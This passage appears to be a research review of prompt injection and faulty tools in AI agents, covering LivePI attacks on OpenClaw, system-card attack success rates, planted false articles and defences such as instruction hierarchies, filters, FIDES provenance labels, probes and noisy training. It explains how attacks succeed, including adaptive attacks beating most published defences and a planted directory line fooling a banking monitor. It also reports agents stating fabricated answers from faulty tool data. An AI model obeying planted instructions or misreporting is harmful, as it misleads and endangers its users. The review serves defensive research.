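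*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, by installing it on a real server. The competition, in contrast, gave each agent a prepared conversation and often simulated its tools. In *LivePI*, the agent had test accounts for email and group chat, a web browser, local files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The 169 cases varied where the attacker's text appeared and which of five goals the attacker had, such as switching off the firewall or transferring money. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked for concrete effects, such as a sent email or a completed transfer.

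The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column follows from the published results.

| Model | All 169 cases | Email (50) | Local file (50) | Web tutorial (50) | All except group chat (154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2 | 20 | 34 | 0 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 27.8 | 6 | 50 | 0 | 20.8 |
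| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6 | 12 | 30 | 20 | 22.7 |

All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded on all five models. Zhao and colleagues traced the messages through the program and found that OpenClaw labelled tool results as such but gave messages from anyone in the group the role "user". A stranger's message therefore reached the model with the same label as the owner's request. Opus 4.6 resisted 151 of the other 154 attacks, so most of its failures seem to come from the scaffold. Choosing a more robust model may not help much if the scaffold labels a stranger's messages as the user's.

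The remaining four cases used links to code that the attacker controlled. All four worked on every model except Opus 4.6, where two worked. The harmful behaviour was in the code itself, so the agent only had to install or run it as part of an ordinary job, not obey a written instruction.

Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. If group chat had made up half of the benchmark, Opus 4.6 would have totaled about 51% instead of 10.7%. The differences between channels are therefore more informative than the ranking of totals.

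### Anthropic's own figures

The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 reports several tests with very different results. In the first, Gray Swan reused 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked across several models. In the others, the attacker had more opportunity to adapt to Claude. A program called Shade learned to attack the test scenarios by practising on earlier Claude models. For the browser test, attackers developed their texts against Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with reasoning on and without the extra prompt injection safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

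| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused attacks, 1 attempt | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reused attacks, within 15 attempts | 1.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Shade, coding | 9.26 | 9.70 | 2.68 |
| Stronger version of Shade, coding | 56.87 | 86.87 | 90.93 |
| Shade, computer use | 0.07 | 2.50 | 0.18 |
| Attacks in a web browser | 2.64 | 6.04 | 2.09 |

Opus 5 followed 0.4% of the reused attacks on the first attempt but 90.93% of those from the stronger version of Shade. That attacker had trained on the 40 scenarios used in the test and made 200 attempts at each, which few real attackers could do. Anthropic therefore treats the result as a stress test and doesn't expect such rates in ordinary use. But a low rate on reused attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who can practise on the task.

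Fable 5.1's results partly reflect the behavior of other models. If a classifier flags a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity work, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 5 does the same for biology. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, including every request that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one, but these may have contained weaker attacks because the classifier had diverted the others.

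The card also compares Claude with other companies' models on the reused attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of these, and in 24% to 53% against most of the rest. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. The conditions also differed, because the other companies' public services may have had extra protections.

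A model's attack success rate can differ between versions of the same benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, while the September card gives 4.8%. The set reported in the September card had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version, since Anthropic announced its successor on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

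### Why the number of attempts matters

A low success rate for one attempt can become a high one if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Independence means that every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, whatever happened before. This is rarely true of real attempts, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all tasks are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each task, attackers will have succeeded on only 43% of them. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, so the share of tasks successfully attacked stays at 1% however many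 attempts are made.

In published figures, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, those last two rates would be 38% and 99%. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, the rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded by then.

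Successes can also cluster in a few tasks. In the computer-use test in the table above, Shade succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5, and all five were in the same scenario, out of 14. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all five falling in one scenario would have been about 1 in 38,000.

The independence assumption can be wrong in other ways. Attackers will succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from failures, and less often if the company notices their repeated attempts and blocks them.

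An attacker can also send the same attack to many people. If a planted email works on 1% of agents and reaches a thousand inboxes, the expected number of victims is ten. Whether the attempts are independent affects only how much that number varies. If all the agents use the same model and receive the same email, they may nearly all resist it or nearly all obey it.

### Planting a false fact

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested planted facts in four small artificial internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites in total. GPT-5 invented the topics, events and organisations, so agents could not know them from training. The researchers removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without tools in at least two of four tries, leaving 587 questions.

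The agent could search, read articles and make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. In the attacked condition, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first list of search results. This article was written for the question's topic and contained convincing details, such as invented statistics or studies. The true articles stayed available, and later searches worked normally. Each model answered every question ten times in each condition.

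| Model | Correct without the planted article (%) | Correct with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost every question with or without the planted article. GPT-5 answered about 72% fewer questions correctly when the article was present, yet it hardly searched more, averaging 6.61 tool calls instead of 6.45. Models also stayed highly confident in their wrong answers.

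People could still answer the questions using the same search tool. They got 98% right without the planted article and 93% with it, and did not know which condition they were in. Shah and Ozgur tested only a small sample of questions from one artificial internet, so these figures are better evidence that the answers can be found than of exactly how people compare with the models.

The researchers suspect that agents trust the top search result too much, but they didn't test the same article lower in the list. Another explanation is that the article offered a simple answer, while agents had to piece together the true one from several sources. The version without the planted article also contained falsehoods, since 43% of the websites were designed to have low credibility. The experiment therefore measures the added harm from one prominent, tailored falsehood.

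All six models are older than today's best, but the problem persisted after GPT-5. In the DRNOISE experiment, a single false document did similar damage to the newer GPT-5.4.

GPT-5 was also in the competition, where it took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts. The two results are not directly comparable, because many competition attempts were trial and error and the model ran without reasoning. Still, the gap is so large that a model's resistance to planted instructions seems a poor predictor of its resistance to planted facts.

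### How an agent might notice

An agent can sometimes detect a planted instruction by checking whether the user's task requires the action, even if it can't tell whether any of the text is true. For example, booking a room in Lisbon doesn't require sending passport details to an address in the hotel's description, whatever reason the description gives.

An attack is harder to recognize when the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. In the competition's deadline scenario, marking a message as read doesn't by itself reveal the attack, because an agent that sorts email has good reason to do that. The agent has to notice that hiding this particular message would defeat the user's purpose. Some attacks in LivePI also added a false claim, such as that somebody had already approved the action. The agent could check that claim with the user or against an approval record the attacker can't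 edit.

A planted fact on its own doesn't require the agent to do anything unusual. If a user wants a quiet room, the agent should choose a hotel that reviews describe as quiet. It can detect false reviews only by comparing them with other evidence. In the artificial internets, several independent articles supported the true claims, while the planted article cited studies that appeared nowhere else. An agent that looked for a second source could have noticed this.

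On the real web, an attacker can publish the same false claim on several sites, so counting the pages that agree isn't enough. The agent has to find out where each page got its information. If ten websites copy a hotel owner's description of a quiet room, the copies add no evidence. Even one complaint from a real guest about the nightclub downstairs might change the booking.

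## Which defences against hostile tool results work?

The strongest evidence is for rules that the scaffold enforces, which limit what outside text can do however persuasive it is. However, agents complete far fewer tasks under these rules. Trained resistance, filters and detectors rely on a model's judgement, and most of those that researchers have tested rigorously have failed against attackers who adapt to the defence. A false value that the agent uses for the purpose the user intended, such as a wrong hotel price in a booking, can get past all of these defences.

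### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user, then tool results. OpenAI has since added the developer between the system message and the user. GPT-5's system card describes such a chain of command, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), and companies usually train their models to follow one.

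In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI write the rule as

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't

Here *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the source with rank *i*, and *B*ᵢ is the set still allowed after the model has considered that source. A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if it is compatible with everything ranked above it. Taken literally, this rule would let through the Lisbon listing's request for passport details, because the traveller never forbade sending them, and only a higher-ranked message that did so would block the request.

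The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked messages. For example, a high-ranked message might say never to reveal a PIN. An attacking model then wrote a lower-ranked message to get GPT-5-Mini to break the rule, testing drafts on its current version and revising them. A short program checked the response. After training, the model resisted 100% of attacks on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, up from 44%. Its win rate against OpenAI's o1 in chat comparisons fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

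The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. When paid testers could keep revising their attacks on tasks like those used in training, they succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before training. Adding a second model to check the responses cut this to 7.1%.

The ranking also depends on correct labels. In the OpenClaw tests, strangers' group-chat messages carried the label "user", so a model that followed the ranking perfectly would have given those messages the owner's authority. Another limit is that models learn fewer than five fixed ranks, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), while an agent may read from dozens of sources.

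### Filtering results before the model reads them

The simplest defences put markers around outside text or repeat the user's request after it. As *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out, both leave the planted text where the agent can read it, whereas a filter removes it.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, built a two-step filter. In the first step, when the agent calls a tool, a language model specifies the data the result should contain, including their format and limits, such as a date or an age between 0 and 120. It then extracts only those data from the result. Some tasks need a long text, such as an email to summarise, so the second step gives the model the text and checks whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, the model deletes the words responsible.

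The table shows the effect of both steps on AgentDojo under the most successful of three stock attacks. Each cell gives the percentage without the filter, then with it.

| Model | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9 → 48.5 | 56.3 → 52.4 | 26.5 → 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5 → 28.9 | 35.1 → 26.0 | 22.2 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5 → 45.4 | 66.0 → 47.4 | 29.8 → 0.1 |

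The filter stopped nearly every attack, but it cut the number of tasks Qwen3-32B completed by almost half. Much of that loss came from the second step, which often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and deleted it. With extraction alone, and the whole conversation as context, Qwen3-32B solved 72.2% of tasks. The average attack success rate was 0.69%, or about 0.9% without the attack-free runs that Yu and colleagues include. For that model, extraction alone looks like the better choice.

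None of the three attacks was written to get past the filter, which is itself a language model that reads hostile text. Yu and colleagues also describe an attack that the filter would miss. A user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and a planted sentence gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and the agent calls no unexpected tool, so the filter lets the address through.

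### Keeping outside text out of decisions

A scaffold can also prevent outside text from determining the agent's actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a plan-then-execute agent as one in which a planner uses the user's request to set the tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. Text planted in a tool result therefore cannot add a step.

Many tasks don't allow such a plan, because the next step depends on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes agents that handle this by writing a plan with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, and an attacker could still fool the model that reads the screen into taking a branch they preferred.

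Provenance tracking is more flexible. The scaffold records where each value came from and checks that record before any action with consequences. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft, called FIDES. If 0 stands for trusted and 1 for untrusted, a value *z* that the agent derives from *x* and *y* gets the label

label(*z*) = max(label(*x*), label(*y*))

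so anything that draws on untrusted text is untrusted too. Each tool has a rule about which labels it accepts. A messaging tool, for example, might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller wants to see the hotel's contact email address and then pay a deposit through a service that identifies recipients by email. An attacker has changed the email address on the hotel's web page.

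1. The agent fetches the page. The scaffold labels the address untrusted, stores it and gives the planning model only a name for it, such as "address 1".
2. The model writes a reply containing "address 1". The scaffold fills in the real text and displays it, which the policy allows because showing an address pays nobody.
3. The model requests a payment to "address 1". The payment tool accepts only trusted recipients, so the scaffold refuses the call.
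4. The agent looks for the hotel among the traveller's saved payees, which the policy trusts, or asks the traveller to confirm the address.

The page's wording doesn't affect step three, because the check uses only the label. The weak point is step four, where the traveller may confirm the attacker's address.

In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times when FIDES hid untrusted text without enforcing any rules. With the rules on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers ruled them out after reading the runs. These were also stock attacks, but if FIDES's labels and rules are right, a newly worded attack cannot get a forbidden call through either.

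With FIDES, the share of tasks solved when there was no attack fell from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 47.6% in Slack, from 75% to 59% in office work and from 70% to 41% in travel. Some of this drop is deliberate, since several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid. Some of it occurred because GPT-4o handles stored values poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES solved 68% of the travel tasks, so the drop may be smaller still with current models.

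In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to enforced rules. Agents without enforced rules often have to ask a person before every consequential action, while an agent with provenance labels needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. Their improved version of FIDES cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to approve a source instead of an action, so an email with ten jobs needs one approval rather than ten. I find the general argument persuasive, but a user who approves a whole email also approves any instruction hidden in it.

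How much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness also depends on how much of the outside text the task needs. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced comments, reviews and other untrusted parts of web pages with labelled placeholders. This blocked every attack on three frontier agents and preserved their usefulness. Masking would help less when an agent has to judge what the reviews say.

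Attackers can also target provenance records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined a monitor that trusted any payee who had appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. One planted line that looked like a directory entry made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94.0% of 403 banking runs that it had previously flagged. The proposed fix is to trust an account only if it came from a trusted directory in answer to a lookup the agent itself had made.

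### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small statistical model that reads a language model's hidden states, the numbers the language model computes while processing text. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether an agent has read a planted instruction, as in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). Some reach near-perfect scores, but *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that they partly detect the position, length and formatting of the text.

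Detecting exposure to an attack is different from detecting a wrong action, because an agent may read a planted instruction and ignore it. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested whether probes can detect wrong actions. They trained the probes on AgentDojo runs without attacks, in which agents still made mistakes, to predict from the hidden state just before a tool call whether the call would be wrong. They then tested the probes on other tasks, with and without attacks.

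The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a wrong call as riskier than a right one. Each cell shows the figure for the probe, then the figure for entropy, a simple measure of how unsure the model was about the words of the call.

| Model | No attack | Planted instructions | Poisoned tools | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.71 |
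| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.76 |

The probes did not work very well even without an attack, and planted instructions or poisoned tools made little difference. The system override made all three probes less accurate, and the one for Qwen2.5-14B did worse than random guessing. Entropy scored higher than the probes in all twelve comparisons, but only the gap for Qwen2.5-14B under the override was clearly larger than chance would explain after correction for the number of tests. Bhandari and Lingthep analysed saved runs without blocking any calls, so they could not measure how much blocking would reduce the agents' usefulness. But at an AUC of 0.70, a threshold that caught most wrong calls would also stop many right ones.

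A related method changes the model's hidden states to suppress the effect of planted instructions. *CounterSteer* (2026) searched for wordings that would defeat its own defence, and these changed a value in the agent's tool call in 13 of 18 cases. An instruction worded as a bland "correction" worked as well as one that made the strongest claim of authority.

### What happens when attackers adapt

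Most of the low attack rates above come from tests using attacks that existed before the defence did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, measured how much such tests overstate a defence's strength. They tested 12 published defences, some against harmful user requests and the rest against planted instructions. Their attack programs proposed a text, scored the result, and kept and revised what worked. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition.

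Most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised most of these rates above 90%. Marking outside text and repeating the user's request had each held ready-made attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive attacks beat each defence more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automatic search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

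The attackers had large computing budgets and could see the detectors' confidence scores. The rates therefore show what a determined attacker can eventually achieve, not the risk from one malicious email. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors still stop unsophisticated attacks and are worth having as one layer of defence among several.

Defences fail less often when the attacker is weaker. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences for Qwen3-4B that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

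One defence is to train the model against an attacker that adapts, as Guo and colleagues did. This helped against human testers, but when the researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to attack the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising. Using a second model to check the finished model's responses slowed the increase.

The other reply is to stop relying on the model's judgement, for example by separating planning from outside text or tracking where data came from. None of the 12 defences did either, so their failure is little evidence against these methods. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this approach, although it tested leaked secrets rather than tool results. Its adaptive attacker got every secret out of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with their default safety settings. The only defence that held was ordinary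 program code that checked each response before delivery, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

### The right action with a false value

*PROVISO* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to make an extra payment to Spotify. The text of an earlier transaction named a different account, and the agent proposed changing the recipient of a scheduled payment to that account. A guard model allowed the change.

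Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this parameter poisoning. They built 144 pairs of tasks on AgentDojo in which the attacker keeps the intended action but changes a value, such as an account or a place. Without a defence, the executed call contained the attacker's value in 93.1% of cases with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.6% with GPT-4o. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B.

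| Defence | Tasks solved, no attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| Markers around outside text | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| MELON (reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its calls) | 86.8 | 79.2 |
| DRIFT (checks calls against an expected plan and limits on values) | 86.1 | 39.6 |
| CaMeL (fixed plan and provenance rules) | 43.8 | 0.7 |
| AuthorityFlow (decides which source may set each value) | 82.6 | 9.0 |

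*MetaPI* (2026) explains that separating instructions from data does little here because the planted text can pose as a corrected record, which the model may correctly treat as data and still use. CaMeL stops almost all attacks, but the agent then completes fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in *MetaPI*'s own tests, but many runs never reached the planted text.

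Wang and colleagues' own defence, AuthorityFlow, works out from the user's request which source may determine each value. A web page might be allowed to supply a restaurant's name, for example, but not a bank account. With these permissions the agent solved 82.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.7% when the researchers gave each source one fixed trust level instead. Under attack, the agent completed only 27.1% of tasks, because it still needs a correct value, such as the right account, after AuthorityFlow rejects a wrong one. An added repair step raised this to 58.3%. The checks also depend on a language model, which the researchers say needs to become more robust to adversarial reasoning.

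In their tests, the attacker cannot alter the authoritative record. In the Lisbon example, a rule could allow only the hotel's price field to set the price, which would defeat a planted review that gives the price as €120. But if the hotel itself enters €120 and charges €210, the false price passes every check, because it comes from the permitted source and goes into the booking the traveller asked for.

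Research tasks have the same gap. A user who asks an agent to research something on the web has authorised it to use web pages as evidence, and some of those pages may be false. In FIDES, an isolated model can summarise emails without exposing the planner to them, but Costa and colleagues note that a planted sentence could still make the summary empty. The agent would then send the empty summary to the right person. A stricter rule requiring the message's text to be trusted would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending anyone a summary of untrusted email.

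## Can training and checking make agents robust to faulty tools?

Training and checking can both help, and so far the clearest gains are on faults that produce an explicit error. Agents trained with noise give up less often after an error. Where researchers also tested them on clean tasks, they did about as well as agents trained without noise, or slightly better. There is less evidence on implicit failures, which produce no error message. The best evidence comes from checks that compare an agent's claims with its tool results or make the agent confirm what an action did, though even these can miss a wrong value that looks plausible.

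### Why practice with working tools teaches trust

Developers often train agents with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task many times, and each attempt earns a reward, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. The advantage of an attempt is

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training raises the probability of choices made in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for choices made in attempts with a negative advantage.

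If every tool works during reinforcement learning, an attempt that double-checks a hotel's price earns no more reward than one that accepts the price straight away, and it may earn less if the extra calls use up the step limit. The agent therefore gets no reward for learning to check tool results. Imitation training has the same weakness if all its examples show working tools.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that such training can even make models worse at recovering from tool errors. They intercepted a model's first tool call and returned an error message, such as a timeout, instead of the result. The model got credit if it then called the right tool correctly. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's percentage accuracy on 199 short tasks. The last column is calculated from the published differences.

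| Training | Tools work | First call returns an error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| GRPO on clean tasks | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| GRPO on randomly altered tasks | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Training with GRPO on tasks without tool errors made the model slightly better when tools worked and slightly worse after an error. Two other small models changed in the same direction, though one lost only about a point. Imitation training almost eliminated recovery, probably because the examples never showed what to do after a failed call.

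### Training with noise

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with and without noise generated by another model, Qwen2.5-72B. Before a task, Qwen2.5-72B could make the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded without changing the goal. During the task, it altered randomly chosen tool results by replacing them with errors, cutting them short, adding irrelevant details or inserting wrong information.

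Training started with no noise. The agent then made some attempts at each task with noise and some without. Whenever its success rate with noise came within five percentage points of its rate without it, the program made the noise more severe and applied it to more attempts, up to half of them. A trained evaluator model rewarded each attempt according to a list of the task's requirements.

The researchers calculated advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose 80% of the clean attempts at a task succeed and 40% of the noisy ones do. In one pooled group with equal numbers of each, every success would have an advantage of 0.82. With separate groups, a noisy success has an advantage of 1.22 and a clean success 0.50. The agent therefore learns more from successes under noise, and a failure caused by a broken tool counts less against it.

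The table gives average success rates in per cent across six kinds of customer-service and errand tasks. The noisy versions come from AgentNoiseBench. The ordinary training used GSPO, a variant of GRPO on which the noisy training also builds.

| Model and training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks | Share of score lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no added training | 19.3 | 14.9 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 28.6 | 22.1 | 23 |
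| Qwen3-8B, noisy training | 29.9 | 25.9 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B, no added training | 28.7 | 21.5 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 35.9 | 27.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy training | 37.7 | 32.1 | 15 |

Clean training raised scores both with and without noise, but the share of the score lost to noise stayed almost the same. Noisy training cut that share by about two fifths and slightly raised the clean scores. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pattern in a released model that also trained with gradually increasing user and tool noise.

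Mixing clean and noisy attempts in training seems to matter much more than changing the difficulty of the noise over time. On delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B scored 21.5% with the full method and 20.0% when the difficulty of the noise stayed fixed. When every training attempt was noisy, it scored 13.3%, which is lower than the 16.0% it scored with clean training.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Eight of the twelve researchers also worked on AgentNoiseBench, and the four kinds of tool noise used in training closely match kinds used in the test. The paper's appendix also lists tasks from the two underlying benchmarks as training data, although the main text describes synthetic tasks. The agents trained without noise had the same tasks, so the comparison is still informative, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar tools or faults.

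It also leaves open whether the agents got better at spotting false results, because the scores combine all kinds of noise, including noise from the user. One analysis suggests that the training mainly helped the agent stay on task. The noise-trained agent succeeded in 23 noisy retail tasks where the original model failed. In 78% of these, the original model had gathered everything it needed but never took the final step. In one case, it started recommending desk lamps instead of processing a return. Training without noise might also have fixed some of these failures.

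### Borrowing from robotics

Robotics engineers often train robots in simulators that randomly vary friction, weight and surface textures, so that real conditions are more likely to resemble something the robot has practised. Zhou and colleagues applied this idea, called domain randomization, to tool use. Their paper, first titled *When Simulation Lies*, adds noise in four places:

- The text the agent reads at the start, with typos in the request or reworded tool descriptions. The researchers call this observation noise, but it does not affect tool results.
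- The available actions, with an extra tool that has the same name as the right one but the wrong parameters.
- The information for choosing between tools, such as a misleading description or a name that suggests a tool is cheap.
- Tool execution, with an error message in place of the first result.

Across 21 models, the first kind of noise lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Confusing extra tools mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, execution errors by about 30 and misleading tool information by about 40.

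The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the first three kinds of problem and kept execution errors for the test. Compared with clean training, this reduced the loss caused by misleading information from 45.0 to 33.1 points but did not reduce the loss caused by tools with the same name. The loss caused by execution errors fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the model had never trained on them.

So some of the gain carried over to a new kind of noise. The failed runs suggest this happened because the model had become more persistent. The number in which it made no further tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while the number with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. Persistence helps after a timeout, but the test also rewards another call after an "unauthorized" error, when the right response is often to stop. All the execution errors were visible, so the experiment provides no evidence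 about silent ones.

The effect was smaller in a second test of transfer. Training only on typos, rewordings and extra tools raised accuracy from 18.8% to 23.0% when tool information was misleading. Including misleading information in the training raised it to 30.3%.

### Practising recovery

Agents can also be trained on examples of how to recover from faults. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted faults into records of tool use, cut each record off at the fault and had GPT-5 write a recovery. They then trained four open models to imitate more than 50,000 examples, about a fifth of which contained no fault. When a trained agent encounters an error, the system also finds the closest match in a bank of more than 55 known failures and applies the recovery listed for it.

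The table shows the percentage of faults that agents recovered from. The second column comes from a comparison system in which a critic model looked for errors after each call and the agent could usually choose from a list of suitable recoveries.

| Model | No help | List of recoveries, no PALADIN training | Training, no bank | Training and bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 76 | 61 | 90 |
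| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 82 | 73 | 95 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 50 | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 63 | 49 | 80 |

Training alone roughly doubled the average recovery rate, but for all four models, a list of recoveries alone worked better than training alone. As in Bench2Robust, agents seem to benefit a great deal from being told what to try next.

The listed recoveries are mostly standard programming practice. After a server error, for example, the agent should retry with growing pauses and stop after three or four attempts. After a permission error, it should stop and report the problem. An ordinary scaffold could apply these rules to errors that the tool reports, without model training.

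GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that named the expected recoveries, so the grading may favour agents trained to imitate GPT-5. Most of the listed faults come with an error message. The main results do not show how the trained agents performed on tasks without faults.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train agents on their own mistakes. In ordinary GRPO, a task provides no training signal if every attempt fails, because all the rewards are the same. Fission-GRPO keeps the failed attempt, adds an error message that describes the problem and has the model make several new attempts from that point. A separate model writes most of these messages. It has access to the correct call but must not reveal it, and human reviewers found that 96 of 100 sampled messages did not.

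On a benchmark of function calls over several turns, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. Fission-GRPO also raised the recovery rate by 5.7 points over ordinary GRPO. When it used one generic error message for every mistake, accuracy reached only 44.00%, so specific messages accounted for much of the gain over ordinary GRPO. In one example where a file had moved, the agent trained with Fission-GRPO searched for the file before trying again, while the agent trained with ordinary GRPO invented a parameter.

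The tools in this training work properly and the error messages are meant to be accurate, so the agent learns to act on feedback. This helps when the agent has made a mistake, but the agent doesn't practise doubting a tool that is wrong.

Some rewards might discourage agents from doubting tool results. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that failures left in an agent's history make later success less likely, and it adds a reward for the share of tool calls that are valid and can run. A lookup that runs normally but returns a false price would count as valid, while one that correctly reports a timeout might not.

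DynaWeave's training, which did measure silent corruption separately, produced only small and uneven gains.

### Checks while the agent works

Developers can use a monitor to look for problems without retraining the agent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults in real files, databases and a local web server. Between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Typically, the agent accepted faulty data when it first encountered them and based its answer on them.

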